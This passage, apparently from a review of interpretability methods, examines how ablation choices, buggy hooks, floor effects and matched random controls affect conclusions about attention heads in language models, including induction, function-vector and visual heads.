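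In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and says that simple ablation would find the primary but miss the backup. This is true only if the repair is incomplete, because if the backup took over fully, removing the primary would change nothing either. Ablation can detect the name movers because the model does not recover the last 0.28 of the margin.

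It is unclear how common full overdetermination is. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. But researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which can exclude every member of a redundant group. Mueller also points out that if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will tend to miss those kinds.

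Joint ablation can show that a behaviour depends on having at least one of two heads, if the behaviour survives when either head alone is ablated but fails when both are. It does not show which head produced the behaviour in the intact model, because two heads acting together give the same pattern as a primary head with a dormant backup. Measuring each head's direct effect in the intact model can separate these cases, since heads acting together both contribute, whereas a dormant backup contributes little until the primary is ablated.

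A joint ablation also doesn't show that every component in the set contributes to the behaviour. If heads A and B are redundant, ablating an irrelevant head C along with them would give the same result as ablating only A and B. The researcher can check by restoring the heads one at a time, since restoring either A or B would bring back the behaviour and restoring C would not.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that produces it in the intact model or with the components that would replace it. The answer depends on the claim being tested. In the intact GPT-2 small, the name movers are mainly responsible for writing the name, but the model can usually produce it without them. Ablating them tests only whether they are necessary, so the small drop in performance is not evidence against their normal role.

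Mueller recommends also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. If either of two redundant heads can produce the behaviour alone, this test can identify both without ablating every combination. However, the test shows what a head can do, so a dormant backup could pass it without having contributed to the original answer.

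## Faults in the intervention and the outcome measure

An ablation can do harm that has nothing to do with losing the component, and the outcome measure can miss harm or exaggerate it. Suppose such a fault adds $F(S)$ to the measured damage from ablating a set $S$. The measured gap between the named set $A$ and a random set $R$ is then

$$D(A) - D(R) + [F(A) - F(R)].$$

A fault that affects both sets equally cancels out when the researcher takes the gap between their results. If the fault depends on a property that the researcher hasn't matched, part of it stays in the gap and can be mistaken for an effect of the components' role.

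### What goes in a component's place

Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for the component's output. In the table, $a_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on input $x$, $M(x)$ is the model's prediction, and $M(x; a_h = a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$.

| Method | Replacement for $a_h(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[a_h(x')]$ |
| Resample | $a_h(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random |
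| Counterfactual | $a_h(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is the same prompt with the relevant detail changed |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}(M(x; a_h = a), M(x))$ |

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output does damage. In deletion, later layers lose the information the head had extracted from the input. In spoofing, the new value carries misleading information, so later layers respond as they would to a different input or to a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

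Suppose a head's output $a$ is 6 when the right answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John", and both answers are equally common. Later layers turn $a$ into log-odds of $2(a - 5)$ for Mary, so the intact model gives the right name a probability of 88 percent.

| Replacement | Log-odds of the right name | Average loss (nats) | Damage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Mean (5) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
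| Resampled (4 or 6) | 2 or −2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Zero | 10 or −10 | 5.00 | 4.87 |

All three replacements remove the same information, so losing that information can't account for more than 0.57 nats of the damage from zero ablation. The other 4.3 nats come from spoofing, because an output of 0 makes the model assign almost all its probability to the answer "John".

### Objections to zero and mean ablation

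The mean is harmless in this example, but it may not be in others. *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a network by resampling its activity, argues in its appendix that a component may never produce its own mean. If its outputs lie around a circle, their mean falls in the empty middle, where training has not constrained what later layers do.

Ablation can then either improve or worsen the score. The appendix describes a hypothetical model that predicts a number. On data where a certain module is irrelevant, setting that module to its mean pushes the prediction up. Mean ablation therefore looks harmful if the model was already guessing too high, and helpful if it was guessing too low.

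Replacing a component's output with a constant can also trigger self-repair. In another of the appendix's examples, a model trained with dropout normally uses modules 1 and 2, and falls back on module 3 when module 2 is off. Setting module 2's output to zero activates module 3, which makes module 2 look useless. With resampling, module 2 still appears to be working but its output is wrong, so the model doesn't switch to module 3 and performance drops.

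Resampling has the opposite weakness, since it can insert the signal for a specific wrong answer. A model choosing among three sports scores 33 percent by chance with no information, but it can score zero if every run receives the signal for the wrong sport. The resampled value may also be realistic only in isolation. Li and Janson point out that the components' values nearly determine one another, so changing almost any one of them creates a combination that has never occurred in the network.

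Matched controls cancel spoofing only if the researcher scores importance with the same replacement method as the sweep and the spoofing is as strong on the scoring text as on the target task. If a head's constant output matters on all text, its importance score already includes the harm from zeroing it, but if that output matters only in prompts like those of the target task, the score omits the harm and the gap includes it.

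### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which Li and Janson find by gradient descent starting from the mean. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average over those constants. That average can't be lower than the damage from the best constant, and any excess is therefore spoofing.

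They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name-prediction prompts described earlier. They judged the methods against counterfactual ablation using the same sentence with other names, which keeps the replacement consistent with the rest of the prompt.

| Method | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
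|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The rank correlation of 0.590 is a more serious problem for a matched comparison, because it suggests that components with equal zero-ablation scores can differ considerably in how much information they carry. If zero ablation only multiplied every component's damage by nine, the ranking and the matches would stay the same.

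Li and Janson also searched for small circuits that could do the task while everything else was ablated, and compared them with a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, keeping only the best circuit of the same size caused 29 percent less damage than keeping only the hand-built one. Under the other methods, keeping only a smaller circuit caused 84 to 85 percent less. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other methods inflate damage, since the hand-built circuit came from a thorough study of the model. Their argument depends on that circuit being nearly right, which is part of what such tests are supposed to establish.

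Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because every possible constant may carry some information. It also takes a lot of compute in a sweep, because the best constant for one head depends on which other heads are off. Each of the 1,506 sets in the sweep described earlier would need its own fitted constants. The named and random sets must get the same amount of fitting, on text separate from the test data, because poorly fitted constants make a set look more important than it is. Matching the sets on importance would not correct this error.

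### A defence of zero ablation

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied heads that joined a model's circuits after training for mathematical reasoning, and tested them by setting five to ten at a time to zero. They defend this choice by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from the average:

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both parts of a head's output, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$, so zero ablation is the more direct test of what happens when a head is completely gone. Mean ablation also needs a set of similar prompts to average over, and the paper's prompts varied in length, subject and stage of reasoning.

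Park and colleagues' other reason is a pilot experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with problems from AMC, a school mathematics competition. Mean-ablating five reasoning heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from the circuit of the model before reasoning training. They concluded that mean ablation separated the two groups too weakly to be useful.

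But the two groups may really have mattered equally, and choosing a method because it separates them biases the main experiment toward the expected conclusion. On the same model and benchmark, zero ablation did separate them, but in the unexpected direction. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the heads found only in the earlier model's circuit. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero, which could reflect lost information, generic damage or spoofing.

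Park and colleagues reasonably claim only that a large drop shows the heads are necessary under complete removal. A stronger claim would require controls that, when set to zero, do equal damage on unrelated text.

### Two methods that point to different heads

The choice of what replaces an ablated head's output can change which head appears responsible for an effect. One researcher looked for the head that drives a learned feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature responds when a word appears for the second time, and every test sequence ended with such a repeat. The table shows how ablating four of the layer's heads changed the feature's activity.

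| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 is the source of the feature. But mean-ablating any one of these heads does not lower the feature's activity, and the largest change comes from ablating head 2, which had no effect when set to zero.

One possible explanation is that head 3's average output supports the feature on every sequence, while its variation around that average contributes little. However, the average came from the test sequences, so mean ablation would partly preserve any signal they shared, including what the head writes when a word repeats. Averaging over sequences without repeats would test that signal better. The experiment covered only one layer of one model and did not include resampling.

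Matched controls can't be used to determine which ablation method is right. If the control heads' average outputs supported the feature as strongly as head 3's, zeroing them would weaken it too, and the gap would shrink. But matching heads on mean-ablation scores wouldn't ensure that their average outputs supported the feature equally, so a sweep with zero ablation could still produce a large gap.

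### A hook in the wrong place

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a piece of code that changes values while the model runs. Huang found that a hook in an existing program, meant to remove one head, did not do so. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes all the heads. The hook set 64 of the 768 numbers to zero after the mixing instead of before it.

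Suppose there are only two heads, which output 3 and 1, and the projection produces their sum and difference, (4, 2). Correctly removing the first head gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, 2), which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

Huang measured the effect of every head on copying with both versions. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap. In GPT-2 small, the two versions differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the average effect of a random head.

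Random controls would not reveal this error. Each block of 64 mixed numbers probably has a real and repeatable effect, so the blocks that matter most on the discovery data would tend to matter most on the held-out data too. They could easily beat random blocks, and even blocks matched on importance, but the result would not be evidence about heads. The remedy is to test the code, as Huang does, by checking that the hook zeroes only the requested head's numbers before the projection and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

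### Floors and ceilings

The outcome measure must be able to show the damage from an ablation. GPT-2 small got none of the 200 arithmetic questions right, so ablation could not lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5 percent of Huang's copying examples right, and when accuracy is that high, it may not show a large loss of confidence.

The correct word in the copying task had an average log-probability of −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. Removing one of the five heads Huang selected lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, enough to reduce the probability to 29 percent. The model still gets the answer right as long as no other word has a higher probability, so accuracy might not change.

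Log-probability can also measure further harm to arithmetic, but the result is harder to interpret. The average was −7.44 nats, a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so the model could not do the sums to begin with. A further drop may only mean that the model has become less likely to produce a number.

A floor can hide a real difference between the named and random sets, because it pushes both scores towards the same limit and shrinks the gap. It can also make an ablation look specific when it isn't. With accuracy as the measure, any ablation that harmed copying would appear to leave arithmetic untouched. Matched controls would expose this second error, because equally important heads with no copying role would show the same pattern.

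Accuracy can also magnify a small mismatch between the sets. Suppose that on every prompt the correct word remains the top prediction until its log-probability has fallen by 1.1 nats. If ablating the control set lowers it by 1.0 nats and ablating the named set lowers it by 1.2, accuracy stays at 100 percent for the control set and drops to zero for the named set, even though the two effects differ by only 0.2 nats.

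### Five heads and their controls

With the hook and the outcome measure corrected, Huang ran the comparison with random and layer-matched heads described earlier. Three of the five selected heads are in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. Ablating the selected heads damaged copying more than ablating any of the 1,000 draws of either kind (p = 0.001 for each comparison).

It was much less certain that the five heads were specific to copying. Ablating them harmed copying by 0.139 nats more than arithmetic on average, but 5 percent of the random draws had a difference above 0.163. Huang then reran the experiment with 500 examples per task, having decided in advance to report whatever the result was. The advantage over both kinds of control remained, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads were clearly more important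 for copying (p = 0.001).

Huang's random draws don't match the selected heads on importance, but the published averages allow a rough check. The damage to arithmetic equals the damage to copying minus the difference in damage between the tasks.

| Average damage per head | Copying (nats) | Arithmetic (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.273 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 small, random heads | 0.029 | 0.018 | 1.6 |
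| DistilGPT2, selected heads | 0.586 | 0.094 | 6.2 |
| DistilGPT2, random heads | 0.080 | 0.057 | 1.4 |

In GPT-2 small, ablating the selected heads damages copying about 14 times as much as ablating random heads, but the selected heads are no more specialised for copying. The extra damage is what one would expect if they simply mattered more to both tasks. In DistilGPT2, the ratio of copying damage to damage on the other task is much higher for the selected heads than for the random ones, which greater overall importance doesn't explain. These ratios are only approximate, because the averages for random heads are small and combine heads with very different effects. A proper test would use controls matched on damage to unrelated tasks, preferably ones the model can do.

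Huang used zero ablation throughout and acknowledges that some of the damage may come from values that never occurred in training. Unlike the misplaced hook, this fault would cancel out if the controls were equally sensitive to being zeroed, but matching by layer alone does not ensure that.

### Circuit scores that depend on the method

Researchers who study circuits often ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define such a test:

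- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
- at which token positions to intervene
- whether to remove the signal from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

The name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small originally scored 87 percent. The score is the margin between the right and wrong names when only the circuit is intact, as a percentage of the full model's margin. It changed considerably when Miller and colleagues varied the test.

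| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, but clearly so only for whole components |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Use prompts where the right name comes second instead of first | Higher |
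| Average over more prompts to compute the replacement | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Higher |

The last change sounds trivial. If $m(x)$ is the full model's margin on a prompt and $m_C(x)$ the circuit's, the two versions are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(x)]} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m_C(x)}{m(x)}\right].$$

Suppose the full model's margins on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 86 percent. Averaging the three prompts' ratios gives 383 percent, because the third prompt's ratio is 1,000 percent. In the actual data, some prompts had ratios of tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

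Miller and colleagues also tested methods on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. One of these transformers outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are an "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Conmy and colleagues had used the circuit implied by zero ablation to score three circuit-finding algorithms that use resampling, and none recovered it perfectly. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit implied by resampling, and made all three algorithms work on connections, each recovered it perfectly.

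Changes in overall level affect a sweep less than a circuit score, because the named and random sets go through the same procedure. Measuring damage in nats, without dividing by each prompt's margin, also avoids the extreme percentages. But using controls doesn't determine what information the ablation should remove. If the named heads carry a constant signal and the controls don't, zero ablation can show a gap in damage where resampling shows none.

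The choice of ablation method has to depend on what is claimed about the heads. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only chooses between names. The text used to compute the mean also matters, because an average over name-prediction prompts keeps the signal that a name comes next, while an average over ordinary web text would largely remove it.

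### Averages that hide opposite effects

An effect can hold on average and still be absent or reversed on many inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* explains this by combining two datasets. If an intervention raises the score on the first and does nothing on the second, it also raises the average over both. A researcher who looks only at that average may wrongly conclude that the intervention raises the score on inputs where it has no effect.

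The note gives two examples from its author's research. In the first, a learned feature appeared to contribute to name prediction in general, but its activity showed that it was involved only when the right name came second. The second example is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. As the vector's strength increased, the average moved smoothly as intended, but a substantial fraction of examples moved the opposite way.

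Matching on average importance does not fix this. Suppose ablating the named set does 1.0 nats of damage on 60 percent of prompts and improves performance by 0.5 nats on the other 40 percent. The average damage is 0.4 nats, the same as for a control set that does 0.4 nats of damage on every prompt. The gap between the two sets is then zero, even though they affect the model very differently. Opposite effects can also cancel in a component's importance score, as described earlier, so its matched controls may be components that do nothing.

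The author recommends reporting the variance alongside the average and checking how much of the variance a suspected factor explains, but warns that testing many factors, or dropping examples until the results agree, is searching for a favourable answer. In a matched sweep, the researcher can plot the damage on every prompt for the named set and for each random set. If all the sets vary by a similar amount, the variation may come from the prompts rather than the heads. When there is reason to expect a difference, as with the order of the names, it is better to define the groups in advance and compare the sets separately in each, with importance scores also taken from separate groups of text.

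## What studies with matched random controls found

### Induction heads

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. One proposed mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. If a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again, the head attends to "cars" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

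Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times and scored each head by how strongly a token attended to the tokens that had followed its earlier copies. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent of heads with their averages. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer, using three random draws.

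In the main tasks, the model labeled short sequences with the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar". In one task, "X H X H" counts as Foo because it repeats a pair of letters, and a random string counts as Bar. In others, the label depends on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing gives 50 percent with two labels and 25 percent with four.

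| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% off | Random 1% off | Top 3% off | Random 3% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
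| InternLM2, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing the induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 48 comparisons, which span both models, both budgets and all the pattern tasks, so the control did not overturn the conclusion. But the 48 results are not independent, because they come from only a few sets of heads, and with three random draws a rank p-value cannot fall below 0.25. On the repeated-letters task in Llama, the gap grew only from 26 to 28 points between the 1 and 3 percent budgets, because accuracy without the induction heads had fallen almost to chance.

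On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy compared with none. In Llama, ablating the top 1 percent of heads cut this benefit by 63.8 percent on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8 percent for random heads. The pattern did not hold for InternLM2 on a task that asks what a pronoun refers to, where ablating 3 percent of heads at random cut the benefit more than ablating the induction heads did. Part of the reason is that ablating the random heads raised accuracy without examples, which shrinks the benefit even if accuracy with examples stays the same.

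The induction heads may still matter more in general than other heads in the same layers. Crosbie and Shutova have some evidence against this. On nearly all the language tasks, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more with ten examples than with none, and they found no such pattern when they ablated random heads. But they kept only tasks on which examples helped, so accuracy without examples started lower and had less room to fall.

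Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads on and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In Llama, this did slightly less damage than full ablation on most tasks. In InternLM2, it usually did more. Accuracy on repeated letters fell to 61.2 percent with the pattern blocked in 3 percent of heads, compared with 72.5 percent when those heads were off. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern. However, a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking some positions moves attention to others, and the head may then output misleading information. They compared this intervention with full ablation, but not with the same blocking in random heads.

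### Conditioning on a rival role

A second proposed mechanism for in-context learning is the function vector, a compact representation of the task that certain attention heads write to the residual stream. Adding this vector when the prompt has no useful examples can restore much of the model's performance. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

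A head's function-vector score measures how much more the model favours the right answer when that head's output is replaced, on a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. The replacement is the head's average output over unshuffled prompts for the same task. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2 percent on both this score and the induction score, and in the other five the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. The scores are still related, because a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high on the function-vector score.

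Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top 1 to 20 percent of heads in each ranking, replacing their outputs with their averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. Removing function-vector heads did even more damage. As they removed more heads, the damage from the two kinds of ablation became more similar, and the two sets of heads overlapped more. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 20 percent for induction contains 205 heads, which is enough to include many of the 20 or so leading function-vector heads.

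They then repeated the ablation of induction heads, but skipped any head in the top 2 percent for function vectors and took the next induction head on the list. In models above one billion parameters, removing these induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Skipping the leading induction heads when ablating function-vector heads made much less difference, and removing the remaining function-vector heads still did a lot of damage. The exclusion therefore changed the conclusion about induction heads in the larger models, which the random control alone had not done.

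Skipping these heads amounts to conditioning on a rival role. Suppose that people who drink coffee have more lung disease, and that they also smoke more. Comparing coffee drinkers with others among non-smokers shows whether coffee makes a difference once smoking cannot. Yin and Steinhardt do the same with heads, comparing induction heads with random ones after removing the leading function-vector heads from the induction set. If $I$ is the set of induction heads and $F$ the set of leading function-vector heads, the full conditional comparison is

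$$\mathbb{E}[D(M) \mid M \subseteq I \setminus F] - \mathbb{E}[D(M) \mid M \subseteq (I \cup F)^c],$$

where $M$ is a random set of a fixed size, $D$ is the damage and $(I \cup F)^c$ contains the heads in neither group.

The published comparison excludes the leading function-vector heads from the induction set but not from the random sets. As Yin and Steinhardt describe them, the random sets are drawn from all heads, so a random set of 205 would include about four of the 20 leading function-vector heads on average. Ablating those four raises the baseline and could hide a small effect of the induction heads. Drawing the random sets from heads outside $F$ would remove this difference.

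Conditioning on the function-vector score also comes close to conditioning on the outcome. The induction score describes only where a head attends on random tokens, but the function-vector score measures how much a head's output improves answers on in-context tasks. Heads that rank high on it therefore tend to be those whose removal harms such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt limited the problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing on others. But if some heads help by copying and therefore score highly on both, excluding them means counting all the damage from their removal as an effect of the function vector. This is a real possibility, because Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models began as induction heads and changed later in training, while no head changed in the opposite direction.

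The induction heads that remained after exclusion still affected another outcome. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which earlier researchers had used as a measure of in-context learning. In most of the models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. Heads whose removal has no more effect than random ablation on one outcome can therefore still clearly matter for another.

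Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, attributed the effects of function-vector heads to induction heads. This is plausible for Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, since both have well over one billion parameters. But Yin and Steinhardt tested neither model, and their tasks were mostly about language and facts, while Crosbie and Shutova's clearest results came from tasks involving patterns of letters and words.

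### Twelve sets of visual heads

Kadir and Sonntag applied two interventions to the same heads, with more than one kind of random control. Earlier researchers had found "visual" heads by ranking heads on how strongly they attend to the part of an image that a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices within that ranking:

- The question identifies its target by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by description ("Find the truck.").
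- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question or from the answer that the model generates.
- The images are comic strips or photographs.

The combinations give 12 sets of 100 heads, and each set contains about 9 percent of the heads in the model Qwen3-VL-8B. A median of 49 of the 100 heads stayed the same when only the source of attention changed, compared with 55 when only the type of question changed and 84 when only the images changed. Sets from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads, so little of this variation comes from sampling.

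To test necessity, Kadir and Sonntag stopped a set of heads from attending to the image and asked the model which of four things a photograph showed. The necessity score is the resulting drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop on an unrelated photograph that fits none of the answers. The subtraction does little to cancel generic damage, its intended purpose, because the probability of the designated answer on unrelated photographs is already near chance, averaging 0.217, and damage can hardly lower it.

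The steering test forced the heads to attend to one photograph in a grid of four. The steering score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the photograph that shows it, minus the probability when they attend to another one. The table gives the necessity and steering scores, with the average steering score of 20 layer-matched random sets in brackets. The average necessity score of the random sets was within 0.004 of zero in every case.

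| How the heads were found | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photographs | Steering, comics | Steering, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) |
| Position, question words | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) |
| Position, answer | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) |
| Description, last token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) |
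| Description, question words | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) |
| Description, answer | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) |

Seven of the 12 sets beat all 20 of their layer-matched controls on necessity. None of the four last-token sets did, including the two found with the same choices as an earlier study of such heads. The two sets that remained significant after correction for multiple tests were found from the question words with a description, and scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets.

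These figures make the effect sound larger than it is. The random sets did almost nothing, so even a small effect lies many standard deviations from their average. Masking the stronger of the two sets lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.995 to 0.883, so the model still usually answered correctly without those heads' view of the image. In a later test with 100 random sets each, two of the last-token sets scored higher than every control, but their scores were only 0.004 and 0.001 out of a possible 0.716. A trivial effect can get the lowest possible p-value when the controls have almost no effect.

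The later test gives stronger evidence for the other sets. Kadir and Sonntag hid one photograph in the grid from the heads, either the one with the answer or another, and compared the results. Both conditions hide the same amount of the image, so generic damage should largely cancel out. The eight sets found from question words or answers scored between 0.18 and 0.38, or 25 to 53 percent of the maximum.

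### Matching on attention to the image

Layer-matched heads attend much less to the image than the named heads, so the necessity result might apply to any heads that attend to images. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew a second group of 20 controls for each set, matched on image attention using the fifths described earlier. The seven sets that had beaten the layer-matched controls also beat these, as did an eighth set, found from answers to descriptions of photographs.

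The match is probably loose, because each layer has 32 heads, so a fifth contains only six or seven, and some of those are already among the named heads. Attention to the image does not explain the effect. Kadir and Sonntag masked the 100 heads that attend most to images and found a necessity score of −0.002, even though this group shared 38 to 48 heads with each of the sets found from question words.

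Attention to the image is also a poor measure of importance, since a head can attend to an image without affecting the answer. Kadir and Sonntag came closer to testing general importance with sets of heads meant to cause generic damage, such as whole layers, heads that attend mostly to text, and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. They measured each set's importance by masking its attention to text on a question that needs no image, and compared this with the effect of masking its attention to the image.

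| Heads | Drop on a text question, text masked | Drop on an image question, image masked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 found from question words, description, photographs | 0.645 | 0.112 |
| 100 most attentive to text | 0.415 | 0.002 |
| 96 in three whole layers | 0.232 | 0.005 |
| 200 random | 0.718 | 0.006 |
| 400 random | 0.776 | 0.010 |

The 200 random heads roughly match the 100 named heads in importance. The random heads mattered slightly more on the text question, but masking their attention to the image did only about a twentieth as much damage. The named heads are therefore unlikely to be necessary just because they matter more in general. The match is imperfect because it uses a single random set, twice the size of the named one, and measures importance through attention to text, while the main test blocks attention to the image.

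The effect also appeared at every set size from 20 to 160 heads, although it did not grow steadily with size. For the set found on comics, the necessity score was 0.036 with 20 heads, 0.041 with 60, 0.116 with 100, 0.204 with 140 and 0.160 with 160. The sets found on photographs also beat all their controls at each size. In two other Qwen models, the set found from question words and descriptions again beat 20 random sets, but with smaller scores of 0.054 and 0.029.

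### Steering and single random draws

No set of heads steered the model better than all 20 of its layer-matched controls, and p-values ranged from 0.14 to 1.0. The set with the highest necessity score steered exactly as well as its random sets on average. Kadir and Sonntag conclude that strong steering is not specific to the heads that researchers name.

The attention-matched controls complicate this a little. Four of the 12 named sets beat all 20 controls, when chance alone would produce about 0.6 such results. These wins call for caution because the named sets share many heads, so the wins are not independent, and because 20 draws are too few for any set to pass a correction for 12 tests. Kadir and Sonntag instead give the wins little weight because the controls vary so widely, but a wide spread does not by itself weaken a result based on ranks.

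The layer-matched draws described earlier vary so widely that a single random set is useless as a baseline. Sets drawn from any layer varied about as much, from −0.36 to 0.77. Kadir and Sonntag looked for a property that would predict which random sets steer well. Layer could not explain the spread among the layer-matched sets, since all 20 controls for a given set have the same number of heads in each layer. Five measures of image attention together accounted for only 3 percent of the variation.

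The paper's additional experiments show how a single random draw can mislead. On eight other datasets, four named sets of heads were each tested against one random draw. The named sets scored from 0.092 to 0.288 and the random ones from −0.141 to 0.009. Taken alone, these results would suggest that steering works only with the right heads. On another group of 11 tasks, a single random set reached 73 percent of the named set's steering score, which would suggest nearly the opposite.

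The strength of the steering may also explain the negative result. Kadir and Sonntag followed earlier work in adding 10,000 to the attention scores of the chosen region and subtracting 10,000 elsewhere in the image, so all of the heads' attention within the image goes to that region. In a pilot study they used a value of 3, which multiplies the weight on the chosen region by about 20 before the weights are rescaled. The two sets with the highest necessity then scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204, and no random set scored above 0.35. Five draws per set are too few to establish that mild steering is specific, but the pilot does limit the negative result to strong steering.

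### When controls do most of the damage

Most random sets so far did little harm, but Bogdan and colleagues had to ablate so many heads that the random controls were harmful too. They studied the "receiver" heads of a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. These heads concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of the model's reasoning. The researchers ranked them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values, and tested the model 16 times on each of 32 mathematics problems.

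| Heads ablated | Receiver heads, accuracy | Layer-matched controls, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

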